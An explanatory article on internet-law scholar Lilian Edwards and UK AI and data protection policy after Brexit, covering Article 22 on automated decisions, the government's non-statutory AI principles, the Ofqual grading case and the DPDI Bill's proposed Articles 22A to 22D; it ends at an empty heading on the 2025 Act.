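# Lilian Edwards on UK AI and Data Protection Policy After Brexit

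## Lilian Edwards and the law Britain inherited from the EU

Lilian Edwards is a British scholar of internet law and emerita professor at Newcastle University. Since the UK left the European Union, she has criticised successive governments for planning to govern artificial intelligence (AI) without new legislation, trying to loosen data protection rules on automated decisions, and choosing not to adopt binding AI rules like the EU's. All three disputes start from EU law. The UK kept the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but has not adopted the AI Act.

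Edwards has worked on law and AI since 1985 and has taught internet law since 1996, according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*. She spent most of her early career at Edinburgh, held chairs at Southampton, Sheffield and Strathclyde, and moved to Newcastle in 2018 as professor of law, innovation and society. Her early research covered online pornography, libel, spam, privacy, and internet providers' liability for what their users post, as she set out in *Lilian Edwards*, a profile by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. Lawyers then saw platforms as benevolent middlemen, she recalled in the Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview* (2025), but by about 2003 to 2005 people had begun to see them as opaque and uncontrolled powers over society.

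Her work on algorithms bears most directly on the later policy disputes. In 2017 she and Michael Veale published "Slave to the Algorithm?", an article on the idea that people should have a right to an explanation of what an algorithm decides about them. They wrote in the subtitle that such a right "is probably not the remedy you are looking for". The article won a Future of Privacy Forum award in 2019. In 2018 they published a commentary on European regulators' draft guidance about automated decision-making, and in 2020 she won another prize for a paper on automated hiring. She had been publishing on the GDPR's rule on automated decisions for several years when ministers proposed to rewrite it.

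Edwards has changed her mind about one of her own ideas, the data trust, a body that would manage many people's data on their behalf. Newcastle University credits her with inventing it in prize-winning work of 2004. She hoped trusts could win collective redress for harms too small for anyone to sue over alone, such as a few spam emails. In 2025 she told the Solicitors Journal that she no longer thought the legal form was the way forward, though she still considered collective data rights vital.

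Besides her emerita title, she is director of Pangloss Consulting, an honorary professor at Glasgow and a visiting scholar at Edinburgh. She joined the editorial board of the journal *Technology and Regulation* in January 2025, according to the journal's *New editorial board member* (2025). She has edited the second edition of the textbook *Law, Policy and the Internet* (2026) with Lachlan Urquhart of Edinburgh and Catalina Goanta of Utrecht. Its 14 chapters emphasise the regulation of AI, platforms and information, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Book Launch* notice, and the editors will present it in Edinburgh on 10 December 2026. The University of Glasgow's *Professor Lilian Edwards* lists a chapter she wrote with Zihao Li for the new edition, on data protection law, the GDPR and AI.

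### What the UK kept at Brexit

The GDPR is the EU's general law on the use of personal data. Lilian Edwards calls it a sensible manual of good practice that requires organisations to have a reason for collecting data, not use it for new purposes, not keep it forever, and keep it accurate. The UK could have dropped the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament carried it into domestic law through the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018. This version, with later British amendments, is the UK GDPR, and the Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it. Many UK firms would have had to follow the EU's version anyway, because it also binds companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour.

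The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also continued to enforce data protection law after Brexit, but its form has since changed. The law used to give all its powers to one person, the Information Commissioner. On 30 September 2026 those powers passed to a new Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

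The new body began without a permanent head. John Edwards, the last Information Commissioner, resigned with immediate effect on 19 June 2026, and his deputy Paul Arnold held the Commissioner's responsibilities during the vacancy, according to the ICO. An independent investigation into concerns about Edwards's conduct, which the office had commissioned in February, ended in June. In late November Arnold was interim chief executive, alongside seven non-executive members. The barrister Karon Monaghan KC also opened a review of the organisation's culture, accountability and governance that month. She should report in early 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026).

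Lilian Edwards criticises how data protection law is enforced. She told the Solicitors Journal that the rules are reasonably good, but that governments in Ireland and the UK go easy on companies because they want investment, and that without serious enforcement the GDPR is "toothless". The 2026 reorganisation does little to address that criticism, since ministers presented it as a change of governance that leaves the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers unchanged.

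Leaving the EU also made Britain dependent on the European Commission for the free flow of personal data from the EU. Under the GDPR, personal data may move freely to a country outside the EU only if the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which is a finding that the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Without one, each organisation has to arrange its own legal cover for transfers, such as standard contract clauses, and small firms can hardly afford to do so.

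The British government accepted this arrangement reluctantly. *Post-Brexit UK Data Protection* (Mc Cullagh, 2023) describes how ministers first asked the EU to recognise British law by mutual agreement, with no assessment by the Commission. Under an adequacy decision, the Commission alone would judge UK laws and practices and could later withdraw its approval, which was hard to accept for politicians who had promoted Brexit as freedom from EU institutions. The Commission insisted, and the UK gave way because of trade. In 2018 the UK exported about £85 billion of services that rely on personal data to the EU, and imported about £42 billion. The government later estimated that losing adequacy could cost British businesses more than £1 billion in trade and £420 million in compliance costs over five years.

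The Commission adopted its decision on 28 June 2021 and set it to lapse after four years unless renewed. It kept the power to suspend, amend or repeal the decision at any time. Every later British proposal to loosen the UK GDPR therefore risked the loss of the decision, and Parliament could not remove that risk by its own vote. Mc Cullagh judged in 2023 that the government had retreated from many of its more radical ideas, and that only a few of the remaining ones would make the Commission hesitate to renew the decision.

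In June 2025 the Commission extended the 2021 decision by six months so that it could assess the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act), which amended the UK GDPR. It renewed the decision on 19 December 2025, after finding that British law still offered essentially equivalent protection. The new decision runs until 27 December 2031, and the Commission will review how it works after four years, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). A parallel decision covers data that police and other law enforcement bodies exchange.

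### Article 22 as the UK inherited it

Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. The original text, in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. That text still applies in the EU, but in the UK the 2025 Act replaced it with new provisions, starting at Article 22A.

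The article does not define "decision". In its 2022 guidance on the original rule, *Automated decision-making and profiling*, the ICO gave everyday examples, such as a website that grants or refuses a loan, or a recruitment test scored by a program. Many such decisions rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. But a decision can be automated without profiling, as when a system marks multiple-choice exams.

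It is harder to say who makes a decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German firm that supplies banks with scores predicting whether a person will repay a loan. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision insofar as the banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The court's press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes such decisions as "prohibited in principle". On that reading, the protection applies even if a person doesn't object, though the GDPR article speaks only of a "right". The court ruled in December 2023, after Brexit, so British courts may take account of the judgment but need not follow it.

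The decision also had to be "solely" automated. Article 22 did not apply if a person weighed up the machine's result before applying it and had the discretion to change it. Typing in the data or giving a token sign-off did not count as human involvement. In one ICO example, software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from automatic records of output, so the decision is solely automated. In another, a clocking-in system flags an employee's late arrivals, but a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning, so Article 22 does not apply. Whether a decision was solely automated therefore depended on what the human reviewer did, which an outsider can rarely see.

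The decision also had to have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. A legal effect changes someone's legal status or rights, as when a system decides whether a claimant is entitled to housing benefit. A similarly significant effect is an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. Examples include automatically refusing someone credit online and choosing whom to interview purely from the results of an online test. Recommending television programmes would not normally qualify. The ICO told organisations in doubt to consider the person's finances, health, reputation and job prospects, and warned that a decision that matters little to most people could be significant for someone vulnerable, such as a child.

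A decision that met all these conditions was lawful only on one of three grounds:

- **Contract.** The decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The ICO did not read "necessary" as "essential", but it expected a targeted and reasonable method, and the least intrusive one that would reasonably do the job.
- **Law.** The EU text refers to the law of the Union or a member state; the UK version, as Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces it, refers to decisions "required or authorised by domestic law". No statute had to mention automation. An organisation with a general legal power could rely on it if automation was the most appropriate way to use that power, and if it could show that this was reasonable.
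- **Explicit consent.** The person had expressly agreed, after learning that the decision would be entirely automated.

The article set a stricter test for special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation could base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case it needed suitable safeguards.

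An organisation that lawfully made an automated decision still had duties to the person affected. If the decision relied on contract or consent, the organisation had to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If a law authorised the decision, that law had to set out the safeguards. The ICO expected the reviewer to be qualified, to have authority to change the outcome and to consider any new evidence. It gave organisations a month to respond, or up to three for complex cases. Other articles of the GDPR required organisations to disclose that they were using automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences.

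Article 22 does not list a right to an explanation of the particular decision. That phrase comes from recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble. The recital's legal force is uncertain, which gave rise to the debate that Lilian Edwards and Veale joined in 2017.

For example, an applicant might fill in an online loan form and have a program check their credit score and refuse the loan at once. Article 22 applies because no employee has looked at the case and refusal of credit is a significant effect. The lender can probably rely on the contract ground, but it must still tell the applicant that a machine made the decision and roughly on what basis, and give them a way to have a person review it.

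### The EU AI Act

The AI Act governs AI systems themselves, while the GDPR governs the use of personal data. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing (Madiega, 2024), describes the Act as the world's first binding law to cover AI across all sectors. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses, including, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places and emotion recognition at work or in schools, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. High-risk uses, such as systems for hiring, welfare or assessing creditworthiness, are legal if they meet certain conditions. These fall mostly on the developer at the design stage, but deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else built, also have duties. Transparency rules require labels on chatbots and deepfakes. A separate set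 of rules, which began to apply in August 2025, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Most other uses of AI fall outside the Act's binding duties, which Lilian Edwards says people often miss. The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. In June 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

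### Timeline, 2021 to 2025

- **September 2021:** The government opened a consultation on reforming data protection law, *Data: A New Direction*.
- **June 2022:** It published its response.
- **July 2022:** Ministers introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill). In the same month they published a policy paper outlining a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation (the 2022 policy paper).
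- **September 2022:** The government paused the bill after Liz Truss replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister.
- **October 2022:** Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, told the Conservative Party conference that the UK would replace the GDPR with its own system.
- **March 2023:** Donelan introduced a second version of the DPDI Bill. The government published its fuller AI plans for consultation (the 2023 white paper).
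- **May 2024:** Parliament dissolved for a general election, and the DPDI Bill fell.
- **October 2024:** The new Labour government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords.
- **June 2025:** The bill received Royal Assent and became the 2025 Act.

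## The 2022 and 2023 plans to regulate AI without new law

In July 2022 the Conservative government outlined a plan to govern AI through a short set of principles, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. The plan initially included no AI law, no AI regulator and no new powers for existing regulators. Lilian Edwards criticised the outline soon after it appeared. Ministers developed the plan in a white paper in March 2023 and kept most of it when they responded to the consultation in February 2024.

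### How the plan worked

No British statute dealt specifically with AI, but data protection, equality and financial services law all covered some uses of it. In its policy paper *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport accepted that businesses found this mix of laws hard to follow. Regulators' responsibilities overlapped in some places and left gaps in others, and their powers differed. For example, the ICO could fine organisations for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine them for breaking equality law.

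The government proposed six principles, building on a set the UK had already endorsed at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, listed five because officials had merged the first two.

| 2022 policy paper | 2023 white paper |
|---|---|
| Ensure that AI is used safely | Safety, security and robustness |
| Ensure that AI is technically secure and functions as designed | (merged with the above) |
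| Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Embed considerations of fairness into AI | Fairness |
| Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance | Accountability and governance |
| Clarify routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress |

Each regulator would interpret the principles for its own sector, deciding, for example, what counted as fair and when fairness was relevant, "which it may not always be". Ministers asked regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. They also declined to define AI in law, and named two characteristics instead. AI is adaptive, because it works from patterns learned from data, which can make its results hard to explain. It is autonomous, because it can act without continuous human control, which can make it hard to say who is responsible.

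More than 130 organisations and individuals responded to the 2022 policy paper, and many wanted stronger central coordination. In the white paper, the government therefore promised central functions to monitor the framework, keep a register of AI risks and look for gaps between regulators. It also expected to ask Parliament later to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Even this duty would have left them wide discretion, since a regulator could consider a principle and conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers said they would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

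The government's main reason for not legislating was that AI was changing too fast for rigid rules. Ministers thought a fixed list of risky uses would soon be out of date and would treat very different uses alike. The white paper gives the example of AI in critical infrastructure, where some uses are low-risk, such as detecting scratches on machinery. Ministers also argued that existing regulators knew their sectors best, that a new AI regulator would interfere with their work, and that early legislation would burden businesses, especially small ones. In one of their examples, a start-up wants to use a language model to offer legal and financial advice but holds back because it can't tell what compliance will cost. They argued that clear guidance from the relevant regulators would let it spend less on lawyers and invest more in its product.

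### Edwards on the policy papers

Edwards did not think the principles were wrong. She told GRC World Forums, a compliance news site, that they were "pretty much mom and apple pie for AI regulation", meaning that hardly anyone could object to them. But she also said there was "little that's very right", or even innovative, in the document, although it used the word "pro-innovation" often.

The 2022 policy paper supports Edwards's claim that the principles required little. Ministers wrote that they did not intend to create "an extensive new framework of rights for individuals", and that the principles would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". A defender of the plan could argue that broad agreement is an advantage in principles meant to coordinate many regulators, and that each regulator's guidance would supply the substance later. The plan would then depend on what that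 guidance could compel anyone to do.

She also objected that Britain was out of step. The EU, Brazil, Canada and China all felt that they needed legislation to create "useful, saleable, trustworthy AI", she said, and the US and India would probably follow, while the UK had apparently decided that "none of that stuff is necessary". The approaches abroad differed, according to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023). The EU, Canada and Brazil had introduced proposals covering AI in general, whereas China wrote separate rules for particular applications, such as recommender systems. The EU's AI Act was still a draft in 2022, so her comparison showed which way other governments were moving, but not yet whether legislation made AI easier to trust or sell. Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, predicted in the Financial Times that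 the costs of the EU's draft would drive entrepreneurs and investors away from high-risk uses.

Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, told GRC World Forums that British firms would adopt practices that met loose domestic standards and then find that those practices were illegal in foreign markets.

Edwards made her "apple pie" remarks before the white paper existed, and said then that "the real thing is still down the road". Her known comments on the white paper itself are few. In slides from April 2023 she asked whether the UK would become a "light-touch" haven, a term the minister Nadine Dorries had used for the plan in 2022. Her question is not a detailed critique of the 2023 text.

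In 2025 she made a broader complaint about successive governments' white papers on AI. She told the Solicitors Journal that governments love the word "innovation" but "almost never define" it. Sometimes they mean support for small firms, she said, sometimes open-source software and sometimes productivity growth.

The 2023 white paper fits that description. Its terminology section covers "AI supplier", "AI life cycle" and "AI ecosystem" but not innovation. Elsewhere, the government explains "pro-innovation" as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation", which is circular. The omission matters in practice because ministers planned to judge the framework partly by whether it supported innovation. A rule that slows a large company's product launch but helps small competitors win customers' trust could pass or fail that test, depending on what the assessor meant by innovation.

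### What a rejected job applicant could demand

A person harmed by an AI system would most want to use the principle of contestability and redress. The white paper includes a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software automatically shortlists candidates from their application forms. The government acknowledged that such software may discriminate against groups that employers have tended not to select. Suppose the software rejects an applicant who believes it has treated her unfairly.

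Under the principle, she should be able to contest a harmful decision "where appropriate". But the government addressed its expectations to regulators, and they would reach the recruiter only through those regulators. It wanted regulators to clarify the existing routes for complaints, take proportionate measures, and encourage firms to offer accessible ways to object, including informal ones. In recruitment, it would encourage the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the ICO and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write joint guidance, which might suggest how firms could let candidates challenge a result. Those bodies had no new duty to write it, and the recruiter could ignore any suggestions that went beyond existing law.

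The government acknowledged this limit, writing that its approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". The principle alone therefore gave the applicant no right to reasons, a human review or a fresh decision. But the government asked in its consultation whether the current routes to redress were adequate, so it had not ruled out adding to them.

A job applicant rejected by software had enforceable rights only under older law. She might have a claim under the Equality Act 2010 if the software had discriminated against her because of, for example, her race or sex. She could also use Article 22 to contest the outcome, unless a recruiter had properly considered her application before rejecting it. The government's principle was broader, since it applied to harmful AI outcomes whether or not a person was involved, but it gave her no enforceable rights in the cases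 Article 22 did not cover.

In an annex to the white paper, the government asks regulators to "consider the suitability" of requiring operators of AI systems to justify decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone to the people affected. Article 22 uses the same threshold. The ICO replied that where a system uses personal data and Article 22 applies, being able to provide a justification is "a requirement", "not a consideration", according to Computer Weekly's *ICO responds to UK government AI regulation plans*. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, dates the response to 11 April 2023.

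The ICO put the legal position strongly, given the doubt over whether there is any right to an explanation. Still, it is hard to see how a rejected candidate could contest a decision if the employer could not give grounds for it. The government wrote elsewhere in the white paper that AI systems should comply with the rules on solely automated decisions, and guidance could not have overridden those rules. The danger was that a firm reading the annex would treat a legal duty as something its regulator might or might not require.

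The ICO welcomed the plan overall, but raised two more practical problems. It asked who should clarify the routes for contesting a decision, since this is normally done by the organisation using the AI, which knows its own system. It suggested that regulators might do better to make people aware of their rights. The question matters a good deal to the applicant, because a principle of redress is of little use to her until someone is responsible for providing it. The ICO also doubted that joint guidance on each principle would help developers much, since it might be too general to settle a specific problem. Guidance for a particular sector or use, such as hiring, would probably be more useful.

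### Arguments for relying on existing regulators

Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, supported the plan. He was then interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. In a letter of 6 June 2023 to Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State, Lawrence (2023) strongly backed the white paper's priority of "empowering our existing regulators" while watching for new problems. He worried most that public debate was moving towards "simplistic narratives around existential threats" and away from practical measures already under way.

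The letter does not directly address Edwards's objection, which had nothing to do with existential threats. Lawrence was not arguing against legislation in general, since the practical measures he listed included two bills then before Parliament, the Online Safety Bill and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill. His position was closer to the view that Britain should pass laws to fix specific problems and leave the rest to regulators who know the field.

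Roberts and colleagues examined that approach in more detail and found strengths in it. They argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on where people use it, so a medical system deserves closer scrutiny than one that plans deliveries. Regulators can also adapt guidance without waiting for a new statute. The College of Policing, for example, had issued national guidance on how forces in England and Wales should use live facial recognition. The EU, by contrast, was having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models, and would find such changes much harder once the Act became law. The article also praised British work on auditing AI systems and on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The financial regulator launched its sandbox in 2015, and the idea has since spread to many other countries.

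But Roberts and colleagues did not think the plan would work as it stood. Regulators lacked staff who understood AI and could not match industry salaries, and the government had not said how it would fund the new central functions. General-purpose systems posed a harder problem because the same model can be used in many sectors at once. If regulators interpreted the principles differently, firms could look for the most lenient interpretation. Roberts and colleagues also expected disputes with the devolved governments, since AI affects areas such as health that Westminster does not fully control. They recommended keeping the sector-led approach but giving regulators more powers, more capacity and better coordination.

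The article's position on innovation is close to Edwards's. It calls the idea that deregulation produces innovation a "false assumption", and argues that weak checks would lead to scandals, lost trust and uncertainty about what was legal. It also points out that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it. This was a serious problem for the government's plan, because ministers were trying to loosen some of that legislation. They published the DPDI Bill, which would have rewritten Article 22, on the same day as the 2022 policy paper.

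In a consultation submission listed by the University of Bristol, *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, other academics went further and disputed the claim that the principles would improve at all on the existing patchwork of law.

### The February 2024 response

The government kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators in its reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the approach. She added mostly practical help. Regulators received new guidance and £10 million to build up their expertise in AI, and some had until 30 April 2024 to publish their plans. The government had begun to set up the central functions, and it promised a steering committee of officials and regulators. These measures partly met the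 concerns about capacity and coordination, but the £10 million had to cover many regulators, while AI research hubs received £80 million from the same package.

Ministers also changed their position on legislation. They now accepted that every country would eventually need "some mandatory measures", and set out a case for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They gave no date, but said they would legislate once they were confident it was right. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches data and AI, credited the government with strengthening an "initially light-touch approach" as general-purpose systems emerged.

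The proposed duties would have done little for the rejected job applicant because they targeted developers of the most powerful models. A recruiter that screens application forms is a deployer, and the government kept the non-statutory principles for deployers. She would still have needed the Equality Act or Article 22 to challenge the decision.

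## Article 22 and the attempt to loosen the rules on automated decisions

In summer 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, designed a statistical model to set GCSE and A-level grades after the government cancelled exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual maintained that Article 22 did not cover the results. Lilian Edwards, Rebecca Williams and Reuben Binns later cited the case in their work on automated decisions. The case shows how little Article 22 might protect people. In 2021 the government proposed to abolish it.

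### The 2020 exam grades

Ofqual's *Privacy impact statement* (2020) explains how the model worked for most students. Teachers estimated the grade each student would probably have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. The model then predicted the spread of grades at each school from its results in previous years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. A student whose teachers expected a B could therefore receive a C because of her place in the ranking and the results of previous pupils at her school.

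Ofqual gave two reasons why these were not solely automated decisions. Teachers supplied the estimated grades and the ranking, and the model never changed the ranking. Exam board officers also reviewed the outcomes before signing them off, and could reject them or investigate further.

If every organisation could use the first reason, Article 22 would lose most of its effect. Nearly all real systems rely on some information that people produced, as an article in Prospect magazine pointed out when it recounted the example from Edwards, Williams and Binns. Ofqual's case was better than most, because ranking a class takes more judgement than typing in an applicant's salary. But the teachers had no say in how many students at their school would get each grade.

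The exam boards' review comes closer to the human involvement that the ICO's guidance described. The officers checked results by subject and, where appropriate, by school, and looked more closely at anything that seemed odd. But Ofqual described no routine check on whether each student's grade was right.

No court settled the question. On 17 August 2020 ministers and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and used the teachers' predictions instead, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020). The model had lowered the results of strong students at schools with no history of high grades. In a statement reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO had repeated Ofqual's position without endorsing or rejecting it, and told worried students to contact their exam board first.

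Edwards, Williams and Binns also wanted reform, but they wanted to tighten the rules rather than loosen them as the government proposed. In 2021 The Legal Education Foundation, a charity, commissioned them to study the law on automated and assisted decisions by public bodies. The charity was preparing a response to a consultation by the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law. They found that data protection, equality, contract and public law together were "complex, piecemeal and insufficient to secure transparency", according to an abstract of their briefing paper. They also thought existing law made it harder to find and fix a system's faults at the design stage, before it harmed anyone.

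### What Edwards and Veale expected of Article 22

Edwards had doubted the strength of Article 22 since before it took effect. In their 2017 paper *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale called it "a very delimited right". Its main remedy is to stop a certain kind of processing, and its second is to bring in a human when someone challenges the result.

The word "solely" excludes many of the cases that had alarmed the public. American courts, for example, used software to score how likely defendants were to reoffend, and journalists found racial bias in the scores. But judges made the final decisions, so the software was at least nominally advisory. Edwards and Veale asked when a person's involvement becomes so nominal that it counts as none, since people may rely too heavily on such systems, which psychologists call automation bias.

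They also found the word "decision" unclear. A machine-learning model usually produces an estimate, such as how likely someone is to belong to a group that repays its debts, and a person or another program then acts on the estimate. The SCHUFA judgment later dealt with part of this problem.

Another difficulty is that Article 22 protects individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. Edwards and Veale discussed the work of Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher who searched for names associated with black and white Americans. On one website, the names associated with black people were 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney belonged to the group that the adverts stigmatised, but it is hard to say that Google made a decision about her in particular, or that an advert she could ignore affected her significantly.

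Even where Article 22 applies, Edwards and Veale were unsure how much a human reviewer could add. A person can easily see that an advert is offensive, but may do no better than the machine, or even worse, when a model combines a great many factors. They had more hope for data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks of a system before using it, and for letting regulators and campaign groups inspect whole systems. Edwards and Veale wanted better scrutiny of algorithms, and nothing in their article suggests that people would be safer without Article 22's restriction, although ministers could have used some of these points to argue that it did not work well.

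These works came out before the DPDI Bill, so they show what Edwards thought of the law the bill would have replaced, not what she thought of the bill.

### The call to abolish Article 22

In June 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative politicians, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, recommended removing Article 22. Boris Johnson had asked them to find post-Brexit reforms. According to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*, they argued that the provision made it "burdensome, costly and impractical" to automate routine work, because an organisation had to keep a separate manual process for people who opted out. They added that the law often blocked automated systems that performed better than people, but did not restrict human-reviewed decisions that might still be wrong or biased.

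The taskforce proposed asking instead whether automated profiling met a "legitimate or public interest test". If abolishing Article 22 seemed too radical, it wanted the law at least to permit automated decisions and drop human review. It also recommended data trusts, an idea Newcastle University credits to Edwards, to spare people repeated consent requests.

Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company Eticas audits algorithms, told Computer Weekly that the taskforce had misunderstood the purpose of human review. She said a human reviewer checks results and also represents the organisation that has to take responsibility for them. Without a reviewer, people may find it hard to work out whom to hold liable for a mistake. This is a better defence of human review than the claim that people judge more accurately than software, because it holds even where the software is more accurate.

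The government's September 2021 consultation took up the proposal more cautiously. It accepted that some high-risk decisions might need human review, but said that organisations were unsure when the safeguards applied. Neil Ross of the trade body techUK told Tech Monitor that industry had not been asking for Article 22 to be abolished. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands, doubted that abolishing it would do much for innovation, since courts and regulators rarely applied it and most AI decisions fell outside it. Abolition would, however, take away a refused borrower's right to ask a person at the bank to reconsider.

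If Article 22 covers so little that removing it would hardly help business, as its defenders argue, keeping it may not protect many people either. But Borgesius's loan example shows why it could still matter a good deal to the few it does cover.

In June 2022 ministers dropped the plan to abolish Article 22, conceding that the vast majority of respondents had opposed it and considered human review of important decisions a key safeguard. The Law Gazette reported that they would instead recast the article as "a right to specific safeguards". The government claimed that its data reforms as a whole could save businesses £1 billion a year, but that figure does not separate out the savings from changing the rules on automated decisions.

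### Articles 22A to 22D

The DPDI Bill turned this promise into four new articles. In the version before the Commons at the end of 2023, UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, they worked as follows:

- Article 22A defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test had to consider how far the decision rested on profiling.
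- Article 22B kept a restriction on significant decisions that used special category data.
- Article 22C required safeguards for every significant solely automated decision. The organisation had to give the person information about the decision, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D let ministers change some of these terms by regulation.

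The old Article 22 restricted significant decisions made solely by automated means unless one of its three grounds applied. The bill generally allowed these decisions as long as the organisation provided the required safeguards. It kept the restriction mainly for special category data.

The new definition improved on the old text in one way. The test became whether a person was meaningfully involved "in the taking of the decision", which made it harder to argue, as Ofqual did, that human work at an earlier stage is enough. But Article 22D let ministers declare whether particular kinds of case counted as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could have used this power to put a grading system like Ofqual's outside the rules or inside them. Ministers could also decide which effects counted as "similarly significant", and add to or vary the safeguards.

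### A refused loan under the old and new texts

In another version of the loan example, software refuses an online application based on the applicant's income and credit history. Under the old Article 22, the lender would probably have relied on the contract ground, and would have had to show that automating the decision was necessary in the ICO's sense.

Under the bill, the lender would not have to show this. It would still need a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, but it could rely on its ordinary legitimate interests. It could not use the bill's new list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which ministers could extend. The applicant's rights after the refusal would be much the same under either text, but she could no longer object that the lender had no need to automate the decision.

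If the form also asked about serious illness and the software used her answer, the lender would be handling special category data. Under the old text it would in practice have needed her explicit consent, because a commercial lender would struggle to show a substantial public interest. The bill kept nearly the same rule. The lender could rely on contract only if there was also a substantial public interest. If it relied on consent, the decision had to rest "entirely" on data she had explicitly agreed to let it use, so it seems her consent would have to cover her income and credit history as well as her illness.

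A harder case arises if the software never asks about her health but draws on purchases that tend to go with illness. Edwards and Veale had described a similar problem in online advertising, where pieces of ordinary data can together stand in for race. They called it a Catch-22 that a person may need an explanation of the system to find out whether it used special category data, but may have to show that it did before she can claim an explanation. This problem would matter more under the bill, because the kind of data would largely determine whether the lender could automate the decision freely.

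### The objections and the defence

The main objections to the new articles came from campaigners. In its *Evidence submission on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No. 2)* (2023), the legal charity Public Law Project told Parliament's human rights committee that the bill reversed the presumption against solely automated decisions. It also argued that a decision can do serious harm without using special category data. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated data-matching system wrongly demanded repayment of benefits from more than 300,000 people. A Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud used data as innocuous as household water consumption.

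Public Law Project also wanted ministers to be able to add safeguards but not vary them, because regulations would get "little, if any, parliamentary oversight". This was somewhat overstated, because both Houses had to approve the regulations, although they could not amend them.

Its other proposal would have gone further than the old law by requiring safeguards wherever automation played a significant part in a decision, even if a human reviewed the result. The Home Office, for example, used a tool to choose which couples to investigate for sham marriages. The tool flagged between 20% and 25% of Bulgarian and Greek couples, compared with about 10% of Indian couples, and the Home Office did not tell couples that software had selected them. Officials then carried out the investigations, so neither the old Article 22 nor the bill would clearly have covered the final decision. Edwards had pointed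 out the same weakness in 2017 and again through the Ofqual case.

Supporters of looser rules could answer that human review often protects people less than it is meant to. Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told Tech Monitor that staff were very unlikely to overrule a credit or insurance score, since they might face liability or discipline if they did. On this view, the old restriction burdened firms without reliably improving decisions. But the bill still included human intervention among its safeguards, so if Tene is right, that safeguard is weak too.

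Supporters could also point to international standards. David Erdos, a scholar of data protection law at Cambridge, thought the changes complied with Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, had examined a draft of that treaty as a source of newer rights to an explanation. The treaty gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision that significantly affects them unless someone takes their views into account, and the bill let them make representations. Erdos's point answers the charge that Britain was abandoning international norms, though a law can meet an international minimum and still protect people less than the law it replaces.

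### The 2025 Act

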